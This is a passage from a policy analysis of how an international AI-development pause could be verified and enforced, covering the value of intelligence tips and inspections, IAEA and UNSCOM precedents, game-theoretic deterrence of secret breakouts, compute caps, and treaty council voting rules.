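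The AI Futures Project has published one of the few estimates of how much all these sources would miss. It assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A competently. With 80% confidence, the project estimates that China could then divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, far above the range that worries Koopmanschap and Barten, partly because the estimate assumes a deal in 2029, when there would be many more chips. The post adds that team members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

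That interval describes only how much a country could hide when the deal begins. The chance of finding a secret project later could be much higher, since the project has to keep its staff quiet and its machines running for years. In Plan A's story, better lie detectors and monitoring technology have made both governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. Nobody has tested those technologies against a determined state, so an agency could not count on them today.

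### What a tip is worth

When an intelligence service reports a secret site, the agency needs to know how likely the report is to be right. That depends on how common such sites are as well as on how good the service is.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. There is a 2% chance that a secret site exists. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the service produces a tip, and if it does not, there is a 5% chance of a false one. In 1,000 such cases, 20 would involve a real site and produce 16 tips. The other 980 would produce 49. So:

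chance that a tip is right = 16 / (16 + 49) = about 25%

Only one in four tips would be correct, even though the service detects most real sites and rarely raises a false alarm. Detecting every real site would raise the share of correct tips only to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. If AI-generated noise doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, the share would fall to 14%.

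Now suppose the agency responds to each tip with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects. Suppose also that inspectors recognise a secret site 90% of the time when it is there, and wrongly report one 1% of the time when it is not. On average, they would confirm 14.4 of the 16 correct tips and wrongly confirm about 0.5 of the 49 false ones.

| What the agency knows | Chance of a secret site |
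|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| The service has looked and reports nothing | 0.4% |
| A tip | 25% |
| A tip, and inspectors find a site | 97% |
| A tip, and inspectors find nothing | 3% |

Intelligence and inspections are complements because each makes the other more valuable. After a tip, the chance that a secret site exists is still only 25%. An inspection comes close to settling the question, although a clean result leaves slightly more suspicion than there was before the tip. Without tips, inspectors choosing among these 1,000 cases would find one secret site in about 56 visits. If they investigated only the cases with tips, they would need between four and five.

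A second intelligence report can partly replace an inspection. If another service with the same accuracy independently reported the same site, the chance that the site holds an undeclared project would rise from 25% to 84% without any inspection. But reports that seem independent often share a source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied mainly on one defector, who had told German intelligence a story he invented. An agency should trace each report to its original source before treating it as independent confirmation.

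A country might also refuse to let the inspectors in. If guilty countries refuse 60% of the time and innocent ones 10%, a refusal raises the chance that the country is cheating from 25% to 66%. If innocent countries refuse 30% of the time, because they have military secrets to protect, the chance rises only to 40%. Agreeing on ways to inspect sensitive sites would therefore also make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating, because innocent countries would have less reason to refuse.

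Governments may be reluctant to ask for these inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member requested one in the first 25 years. Given the numbers above, a government that acted on every tip would be publicly wrong about three times out of four. If the agency made short-notice visits every month, including some to randomly chosen sites, nobody would be embarrassed when a visit found nothing.

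### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

The IAEA faced most of these problems in its first year of full inspections in North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had produced a small amount, about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Laboratory analysis, partly in the United States, indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have more than it had declared.

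The samples could not show inspectors where to look, but the United States supplied satellite photographs of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste. Testing the waste might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. The photographs also appeared to show attempts to disguise the sites. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both sites. American officials showed the photographs to the IAEA's board in a closed meeting, and the board supported the demand.

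North Korea said the two sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and objected that the IAEA was using intelligence from a hostile country. It refused the inspection and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board then declared North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council.

The detection worked well. The IAEA's own measurements made the American photographs believable, and the photographs showed the inspectors where to look. Neither would have been as persuasive alone, especially to board members who distrusted Washington. But the inspectors never got the access they had demanded, so the agency knew the declaration was false without knowing how much plutonium was missing. An AI agency could likewise have good evidence that chips were missing but not know what had been trained on them.

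### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) depended on governments much more heavily. The Security Council set it up in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programs. Governments lent it most of its staff, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. Because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, UNSCOM also began to intercept Iraqi radio traffic, using equipment and analysis from foreign intelligence services.

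In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this operation for its own spying. According to the reports, American agents had worked under cover as inspectors, and the eavesdropping equipment had collected Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders denied knowingly letting the commission spy for anyone. Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage for years, and people who had dismissed the accusation as an excuse now had to concede that it was partly true.

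The scandal was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. But the reports destroyed what support UNSCOM still had in the Security Council, which replaced it a year later. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, nearly four years after they had left.

Blix led the new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and changed the rules so that the UN employed the staff directly and governments could give tips but received no intelligence in return. Blix said in 2003 that inspectors had found anything in only three of the cases they followed up, and none involved weapons of mass destruction. The governments had been confident in their tips, so a 25% tip is not too pessimistic an example.

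### Who should do the looking

An AI agency could employ its own analysts, rely on tips from states, or leave the United States and China to verify each other directly.

The agency's own analysts could publish their evidence, and no government could stop their work. The IAEA already uses commercial satellite images this way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a small group can find data centres from news, satellite images, permits and company announcements. But Epoch AI has located the buildings for only about 15% of frontier chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Images also do not show who is using the chips inside. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal this, because rental deals are sometimes secret. Analysts with public sources would probably miss a well-run state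 project.

Tips from governments would give the agency information from spies, intercepted messages and the best satellites, but would also let those governments decide what it learns. A government might hold back a tip about an ally, pass on a weak one to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory, or, to protect a source, remove the details the agency needs to check a tip. Without its own analysts, the agency would have no way to tell a good tip from a bad one.

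Direct verification lets countries check each other's compliance without an intermediary. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear treaties mainly with their own satellites and inspectors, and each trusted its own evidence. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on doing the same. But other countries would have to trust the two powers' findings, and most have no satellites or spies capable of checking them. A U.S. accusation would convince few people in China, and probably not many in India or Brazil.

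The best arrangement is probably one in which the United States and China keep watching each other, as they will anyway, and the agency has enough analysts to check their tips against chip records and images, and its own inspectors to visit the sites. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would also be worth copying, but it conflicts with MIRI's draft, which requires the agency to pass everything it learns to both powers. The draft's rule assures each power that the agency is hiding nothing from it, but it also gives each power's intelligence services whatever inspectors learn on the other's territory. As a compromise, both powers could take part in each inspection and see the evidence that bears on the tip, while the agency keeps or destroys everything else. Both governments would have to trust the agency's staff to do that, and after UNSCOM they would have good reason to ask who pays those staff.

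## How much monitoring deters a secret breakout, and for how long

A breakout is an advance in capability, secret or open, by a party that had agreed to pause. Monitoring deters a breakout if it makes keeping the agreement a better bet than cheating. No mix of inspectors, satellites and spies will find every secret project, but deterrence can take much less than certain detection, because a government thinking about cheating has to consider what happens if the attempt fails.

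### Making cheating a bad bet

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the American arms-control agency commissioned some of the first serious work on inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with fare dodging on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60. If inspectors check one trip in 20, a fare dodger pays an average of 3 euros a trip, the same as an honest passenger. If they check slightly more often, buying a ticket is cheaper on average, even though a dodger would still get away with almost 19 trips out of 20.

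A state that has signed an arms treaty faces a similar choice. It gains something if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses something if inspectors catch it. Measuring both against what it gets by complying, the state does better to comply if:

chance of escaping detection < loss / (loss + gain)

If a violator would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, inspectors need to catch just over half of all violations to deter it. If it would lose nine times as much as it would gain, they need to catch just over 10%.

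False alarms complicate deterrence. An inspector who expects a state to comply has little reason to inspect it, because any alarm would be false and would hurt both sides. But a state that expects no inspection has a strong incentive to cheat. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) shows that the state can do best by complying if the inspector announces its strategy in advance and the announcement is believed. A pause agency could make such an announcement believable by publishing its inspection standards and securing several years of funding at once.

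The agency should keep the dates of its visits secret. In a game by Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count them. A state that has just watched the inspectors leave knows it has some time. Avenhaus analyses a year with one surprise inspection and a thorough check at the end, where the state gains more the longer it cheats. If both inspections are perfect and the state can see when the surprise inspection happens, the penalty must be at least half of what the state would gain from a full year of cheating. If the state cannot see it, the formulas give about 37%. The agency can therefore deter cheating with a smaller penalty if it uses checks the state cannot see, such as buying satellite images on random dates.

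### Four outcomes for two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to two countries that have paused AI, a leader and a follower six months behind. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. When both pause or both race, they share control equally. Active development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe depends on how many countries are advancing.

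| What the country and its rival do | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival keeps waiting | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting and the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets more by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

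Now suppose that monitors may discover a breakout while the other country can still respond. That country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of a discovery in time, the cheater expects p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying if:

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%

Avenhaus's formula gives the same answer, since a cheater in this game gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, and 1.5 / 2.2 is 68%.

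The monitors have a limited time to make the discovery. The response window is the time in which a country can still answer a breakout before losing its strategic position. Gan sets it at 12 months when the pause begins. Monitoring intensity, m, is the expected number of findings per month if a party were cheating. If findings come at random at this rate, the chance of getting through a window of w months without one is e^(−mw). To deter, the agency must bring this down to 68%, which requires mw to be at least 0.383. So:

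minimum monitoring intensity = 0.383 / window

With a 12-month window, the minimum detection rate is 0.032 a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a project that existed throughout.

Each country also has to be willing to pay. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, in the same units as the payoffs. A country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so the most it will pay for is:

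maximum monitoring intensity = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month

At the start, the minimum is well below this maximum. Monitoring at the minimum lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both should be willing to sign. But a country that expects its rival to race will race too, so each also needs a reason to expect the other to comply.

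### Deterrence without reassurance

In this example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a breakout, but a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agency could therefore tell governments that a breakout isn't worth the risk, without being able to assure them that it would fail.

Monitoring has two purposes, according to a book on verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It deters violations by threatening to expose them, and it builds confidence by showing that the parties comply. Monitoring at Gan's minimum does little for confidence. A government that thinks there is a 10% chance its rival is already cheating would still put the chance at 7% after the monitors had found nothing for 12 months. It might well decide to prepare a secret project of its own, just in case.

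Governments would probably want a much lower chance of a successful breakout. To hold it to 10%, the agency needs:

m ≥ ln(10) / 12 = 2.303 / 12 = 0.192 findings a month

This much monitoring is six times the minimum needed for deterrence and 3.5 times the most that the countries would pay for. It would cost each country 5.2, but a pause is worth only 2.5 to each before monitoring costs. If they spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout in the first year would still succeed 51% of the time.

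So in this example the agreement depends on governments weighing the odds correctly and sharing roughly the values Gan gives them. A ruler who overestimates a project's secrecy, or badly wants to win, could try it and would more likely than not succeed. The agreement is therefore a weak safeguard against superintelligence and does not amount to control over secret projects, though it may still be better than no agreement, which leads both countries to race in Gan's game.

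### Why the agreement weakens

*The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines "adequate" arms-control verification as enough to detect militarily significant cheating in time to offset the cheater's advantage. The IAEA has a comparable deadline for each kind of nuclear material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These times depend on the material and the processing it needs, so they change little over the life of a treaty.

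The corresponding time for AI could shrink every month. Catch-up time is the number of months a follower that breaks out needs to reach the paused leader's capability. It is longer than the follower's original lag, because much of a follower's progress comes from copying. As it gets closer to a leader that has stopped, there is less left to copy, and it has to rely on its own slower research. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, and both the follower's own research and the rate of copying stay constant, then:

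catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When copying supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is 2.0, so a six-month lag takes about 12 months to close. Both figures for months come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the share of copying from them, and nobody has measured that share.

While both countries obey the pause, the gap in capability stays the same. But in Gan's scenario compute still doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of compute. A follower that breaks out after one year has four times the compute, and its own research runs twice as fast. After two years, it has 16 times the compute and its research runs four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

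Gan assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the time the follower needs to catch up is also the time the leader has to respond. The next table shows what happens to the agreement if the parties will pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month in every case.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to hold success to 10% | Value of pausing, after paying to deter |
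|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The minimum and the maximum meet when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches that length at month 18.9. After that, the agency could still deter a breakout, but doing so would make pausing worth less than racing to both countries. At month 24, for instance, pausing is worth 0.70 and racing is worth 1.0.

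The agreement could come close to failing without any change that the public could see. The leader would be as far ahead as on the first day, and inspectors might have found no violations. An agency that looked only at the capability gap would miss the danger. The agency should estimate the catch-up time at every review and shorten its deadline for detecting cheating as that time falls. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response or safety research shared by both countries would also make the agreement last longer.

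In Gan's simulations, the risk of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A one-year pause by both lowers it to 27%, a two-year pause to 7%, and a three-year pause to 2.3%, so an agreement that fails in month 19 loses part of the benefit. These figures hold only if all danger ends when the first country reaches the model's highest level of capability. If the second country continues its own, less careful programme, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, so some agreement on safety would have to outlast the pause.

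### Rivals who are nearly equal

The 12-month window at the start assumes the follower catches up mostly by copying. A rival with more chips and better researchers needs less time. The table gives several of Gan's variations, all with the original monitoring cost.

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main case: follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
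| Six months behind, 61% from copying | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, but with the leader's compute and no copying | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in everything, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal in everything, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in everything, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main case. Neither country would pay for that much, so the agreement cannot begin.

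When the two countries are equal in capability, either one is ahead as soon as it breaks out. If that alone won the contest, no amount of monitoring could deter it. The last three cases therefore assume that a country must gain a certain lead before its rival can no longer respond. Suppose it needs as much progress as it would make in the first 12 months of development at full speed. Research capacity doubles every year, so a breakout that starts later covers the same ground sooner. If it starts in month d of the pause, it takes:

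window = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

This gives a window of 12 months at the start, 7 after one year and 3.9 after two. The window shrinks faster than in the main case because this case leaves out copying, which does not speed up as compute grows.

How long deterrence lasts also depends on what each country expects from a race. If the leader would win 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less by pausing and is more tempted to break out. Deterrence then lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. A leader that boasts about how easily it would win a race may therefore make its rival harder to deter.

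These cases are especially relevant to Plan A. Its two countries raise their capability ceiling together for several years before they stop, so they would probably be close to equal when the pause began. They plan to pause for five years, much longer than any case in the table allows. They would also stop at a higher level of capability than in Gan's game, where the pause comes at the beginning. By the end of the period Gan models, AI has made research ten times as fast for the same compute, which would probably leave less time to respond.

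A wider gap gives the leader more time. With Gan's numbers, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Better security at the leading laboratories might provide part of that slowdown, whereas Plan A would make copying easier by publishing nearly all research. A plan that makes two countries more equal and their research more open needs much better monitoring than one with a clear leader.

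### Whether the other country would restart

Monitoring deters a breakout only if discovering one leads to a response. In Gan's game, the response is to restart development. A country that finds its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it prefers to restart, and the rival knows this.

The preference depends on how dangerous a race is. Keeping the other values fixed, restarting is better only if:

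3 × (1 − risk of a race) − 0.8 > 0.6

This holds while the risk is below 53%, and Gan's example uses 40%. But in Gan's simulated scenario, which starts from a 75% risk at full speed, a race between two countries carries an 80% risk. The leader would then rather let its rival get ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so a threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

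In that scenario the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. By then, safety research during the pause has made a race less deadly, so the leader would rather join one than wait. At Gan's monitoring cost, both countries would keep the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The pause would need some other support during its first six months, when the pause matters most.

If the estimated risk at full speed is lower, at 25%, a race between two countries carries a 28% risk and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But a pause is then worth less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The deal in Gan's game works best when governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring but not so much that they would refuse to race.

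Governments' beliefs about the risk therefore matter more here than the true figure. Washington currently describes its lead as a defence, so Beijing would probably believe an American threat to restart, whatever the AI Futures Project thinks of the odds. That belief would help hold the agreement together, but it could also lead to a catastrophe if a breakout happened and the United States carried out the threat.

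Past responses to arms-control violations are discouraging. Deep Cuts, an arms-control project, calls the response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes and points to North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A government could respond to a violation by restarting AI development, which, unlike most responses, doesn't require other countries' permission. But restarting ends the pause for everyone, and if a race looked suicidal, the threat of a milder penalty, such as sanctions, would be easier to believe.

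### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan's payoffs are not based on data, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table in *Against racing to AGI*, where a country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They warn readers not to put much weight on anything except the order of these numbers. The order is enough to show why two countries might race, but not how much monitoring they need. Their numbers have the same order as Gan's, yet would require a 50% chance of discovery instead of 32%.

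Doubling the value of control in Gan's example also raises the requirement to 50%. The countries would pay for more monitoring, because half of the control would be worth more too, but the extra monitoring wouldn't offset the greater temptation to break out. The agreement would end around month 11.

Governments would not be tempted to break out if they thought that even a lone breakout was too dangerous. In the main example, a country that breaks out alone faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it believed the risk was above 34%, it would do better to keep the agreement even without monitoring. Someone who agrees with MIRI about superintelligence would put the risk far higher and see nothing to gain from a breakout. Persuading governments of the danger might therefore deter them more effectively than monitoring, although a government could claim to be persuaded and go ahead in secret.

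The game also treats overtaking the leader's paused systems as decisive, but Gan points out that this does not follow from the rest of the model. In one simulation, the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower gets ahead for a while, but once it has nobody to copy, its research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, and the leader still reaches the top level first, in month 39.6. For overtaking to be decisive, a temporary lead would have to be useful in itself, for example by allowing a cyberattack that crippled the leader.

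Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the first country to build AI as capable as people could dominate the others completely. This matters because, with Gan's other numbers, a breakout is tempting only if it would win more than 78% of the control. If it would win less, deterring it requires no monitoring. But governments would have to believe this, and many people in Washington speak of AI as a race with one winner.

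Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Three out of four intelligence tips in the illustration above were false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false finding makes one country restart when both have kept the agreement. Pausing is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the most monitoring that the parties will pay for falls from 0.0556 findings a month to 0.05. Cheating also becomes more tempting, so deterring it takes a 39% chance of discovery instead of 32%. The agreement ends around month 8 instead of month 19. The countries could wait for inspectors to confirm each finding before they restart, but every month of checking uses up part of the window.

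The game covers a single decision at each review date. Gan notes that repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, because each country would have more to lose by cheating. They could also make it harder if each side kept asking for better terms.

The pace of AI progress has little effect on how long the agreement lasts. When Gan stretches the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 36, the agreement lasts until month 19.1. The growth of compute matters much more. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Growth could also be slower than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, whereas Gan's six-month doubling is fourfold a year. It also predicts that growth will slow further, because each tenfold increase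 in scale adds about a year to construction time. Refitting Gan's equations to growth of 2.2-fold a year moves the end of the agreement to about month 31. That would leave about five of the planned 36 months, too few for the follower to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Month 18.9 should therefore not go into a treaty. An agreement might need to last much longer, or might never work at all, depending on values that the countries' own governments may not know. The decline in the time to respond is more robust, since it appears in every variation where compute grows and there is a window to begin with.

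### Capping compute during the pause

If growing compute shortens the window, the pause could limit each country's total stock of chips and allow new ones only to replace those that fail. The next table applies Gan's equations to such a cap. The first column of results assumes that a country that breaks out can immediately expand its compute at the old rate. The second assumes that it cannot, because the agency controls the supply of new chips.

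| Start of the cap | Catch-up time if growth resumes at the breakout | Catch-up time if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 12.0 months | 15.1 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 10.4 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 6.6 months |

These times stay the same for as long as a cap holds. The agreement needs 6.9 months, so a cap in either of the first two rows would remove the closing date. A cap in month 24 would come too late even if the supply of new chips had stopped. Negotiators would have to agree on the cap while the pause still seemed to be working well, which is a good reason to include it in the original agreement.

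A cap does not help rivals who start too close together. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in about five months, even if neither side ever got another chip.

Better algorithms could also undo much of the benefit. If leaked or published research made a secret project's chips three times as productive each year, the effect for the follower would be like having three times as many chips, and the agreement would end around month 25 even with a cap from the first day. If limits on research held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the agreement would last about six years. A pause at least as long as the five years in Plan A therefore needs both the cap and the limits on research.

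Gan's model makes a cap look like it has almost no downside, because safety research in the model depends on its share of compute and not on the total. That may be roughly right if people do most of the research, but a cap would slow the work if millions of AI workers do it, as Plan A intends. Customers would also have to share a fixed supply of AI services, and chipmakers would lose most of their sales. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a temporary pause within the United States suggests that companies could be required to use all their compute to run existing models, which would avoid some of these problems. This would stop research at declared sites, but the stock of chips would keep growing, and a government could switch them to research on the day it broke the agreement.

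A cap would also prevent the burst of progress that a larger stock of chips could cause when the pause ends.

Enforcing the cap should be easier than finding secret projects, because the agency would mainly have to watch a few chip factories. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that such a narrow supply chain gives anyone trying to restrain AI considerable leverage. If monitoring improved, the agency could gradually relax the cap, allowing only as many new chips as would keep the catch-up time longer than the time it needed to find a breakout and respond.

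## Who decides, and how violations are answered

To respond to a breakout in time, governments have to agree in advance on who may demand an inspection, who rules on the findings, and who may act on the ruling. Existing proposals differ sharply on these questions.

### Three ways to share the power

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, puts an Executive Council at the top, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council controls the budget, challenge inspections, and a technical body that does the daily work. It can act only if both members agree, but either can overrule the technical body. In an emergency, the body's director can immediately lower the limit on training runs or widen the list of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless both members approve it.

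Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies, and public research lets everyone else see what it allows. There is no global regulator. Astral Codex Ten describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, which would undermine safety tests done before release. China's regulators approve of the research, but America's want it banned. The American president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

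PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes an agency like the IAEA that would have to approve every model release and every new training run above a certain size. A treaty signed by all UN members would forbid systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless developers could guarantee their safety. The group suggests requiring approval for models with more than a billion weights. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had more than that, so the agency would have to examine many harmless projects.

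| Power | MIRI's draft | Plan A | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold | The technical director for 30 days, then both powers | Both powers, by bargaining | Not specified |
| Order a challenge inspection | Both powers | Both powers, by bargaining | Not specified |
| Declare a violation | Both powers | Any government, on its own judgment | Not specified |
| Block a decision | Either power | The government that regulates the company, if it can withstand the pressure | The agency can refuse a training run or release |

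If PauseAI's agency copied the IAEA's voting rules, a board of 35 countries would decide most matters by majority, and no country could veto a finding. Enforcement would then pass to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

The rules that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose suit a case against a smaller country, which the United States and China could agree to inspect within hours. They work badly in the most important case, when one of the two powers suspects the other. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese site, China would have to approve the inspection and then agree that it had broken the rules. The proposed inspections are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser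 nor the accused may vote. A council of only the United States and China could not use this rule in a dispute between them, because both would be barred from voting.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other countries would elect the remaining ten. With all members present, eight votes would be enough to order an inspection or declare a violation. The other members could therefore outvote the United States and China even if they voted together, and either country might refuse to join on those terms.

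Scher and colleagues expect their proposed Council to add members over time, such as states with leverage over the chip supply. Each new member would have a veto. If each member independently had a 10% chance of blocking a justified inspection, a council of two would approve 81% of justified inspections, and a council of 15 would approve only 21%. If the 15 members decided by majority vote instead, they would approve nearly all of them.

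The two powers could keep their vetoes over thresholds and amendments but give them up for inspections. Both have already accepted this in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop it, although countries have been reluctant to request one. The AI council would need enough other members that the two powers could not decide such a vote alone.

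### From a report to an inspection

Suppose American analysts find an undeclared building in China that continuously draws ten megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Under MIRI's draft, the case would go as follows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The United States notifies China, the Council and the technical director | Start |
| China acknowledges the message | 36 hours |
| China explains the building | 5 days |
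| The Council decides whether to inspect | No limit |
| China lets the inspectors in | 24 hours after the decision |
| The Council rules on whether China broke the agreement | No limit |
| The Council chooses a response | No limit |

If the Council decided immediately, inspectors could enter about six days after the first message. If it had strong evidence, the United States could skip the questions and request an inspection on the first day. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country ten days to answer. Scher and colleagues cut this to five and think even that may be too long.

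In six days, 10,000 H100s could complete five training runs of the banned size. A run a thousand times larger, which is closer to what might be dangerous, would take the same chips more than three years. The timetable is therefore fast enough to stop a project of this size, as long as the Council does not stall.

The evidence could disappear much sooner. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before the inspection, but sending the trillion-weight model in the earlier example over a one-gigabit connection would take only about four and a half hours. Inspectors would also have to monitor the site's network connections.

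Under Plan A, competitors reading the public research logs might report a forbidden experiment in a declared data centre within hours. The plan sets no timetable for what happens after that, and a secret site would have no public logs to check.

One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan calls it half of a deal because it explains how governments would see and destroy each other's compute, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement short of destruction. International agreements usually narrow what countries may fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are meant to do. A government would want to know the rules before putting much of its economy where a rival could destroy it. The project replied that it had debated adding more structure and would gladly adopt a better proposal. It thinks public research and hard bargaining would still be a big improvement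 on the present.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman finds a similar gap inside each country. Outside evaluators can tell a regulator what a company is doing, but they cannot give the regulator legal authority, procedures for judging a case, or the means to enforce a decision.

MIRI's Council has an advantage over Plan A when the accused is a small country. In a dispute between the United States and China, the vetoes leave both designs dependent on bargaining, though MIRI's sets a deadline for the accused to answer.

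### How long Iran took

Removing the vetoes would not guarantee quick decisions. The IAEA's board decided its most important case of this century by majority vote, and still took years.

| Date | Event | Months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exiled opposition group reveals a secret enrichment plant at Natanz | 0 |
| February 2003 | The IAEA's director visits the plant | 6 |
| June 2003 | The IAEA reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities | 10 |
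| September 2005 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

The board took 32 months to go from the first findings to the referral. In Gan's main scenario, the response window shrinks from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years. An AI project exposed on the day it began would have caught up with the paused leader two and a half years before the referral.

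Inspectors had documented the most important breaches by November 2003, so detection was not the main cause of the delay. The board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work during those talks, which made the delay less dangerous than it looks from the dates alone.

An AI agency could copy the suspension by requiring the accused country, when a formal inquiry begins, to switch off the suspected chips and let inspectors confirm it. Diplomats could then take their time. If the country denied that the site existed, the agency would still have to get inside before it could confirm that the chips were off.

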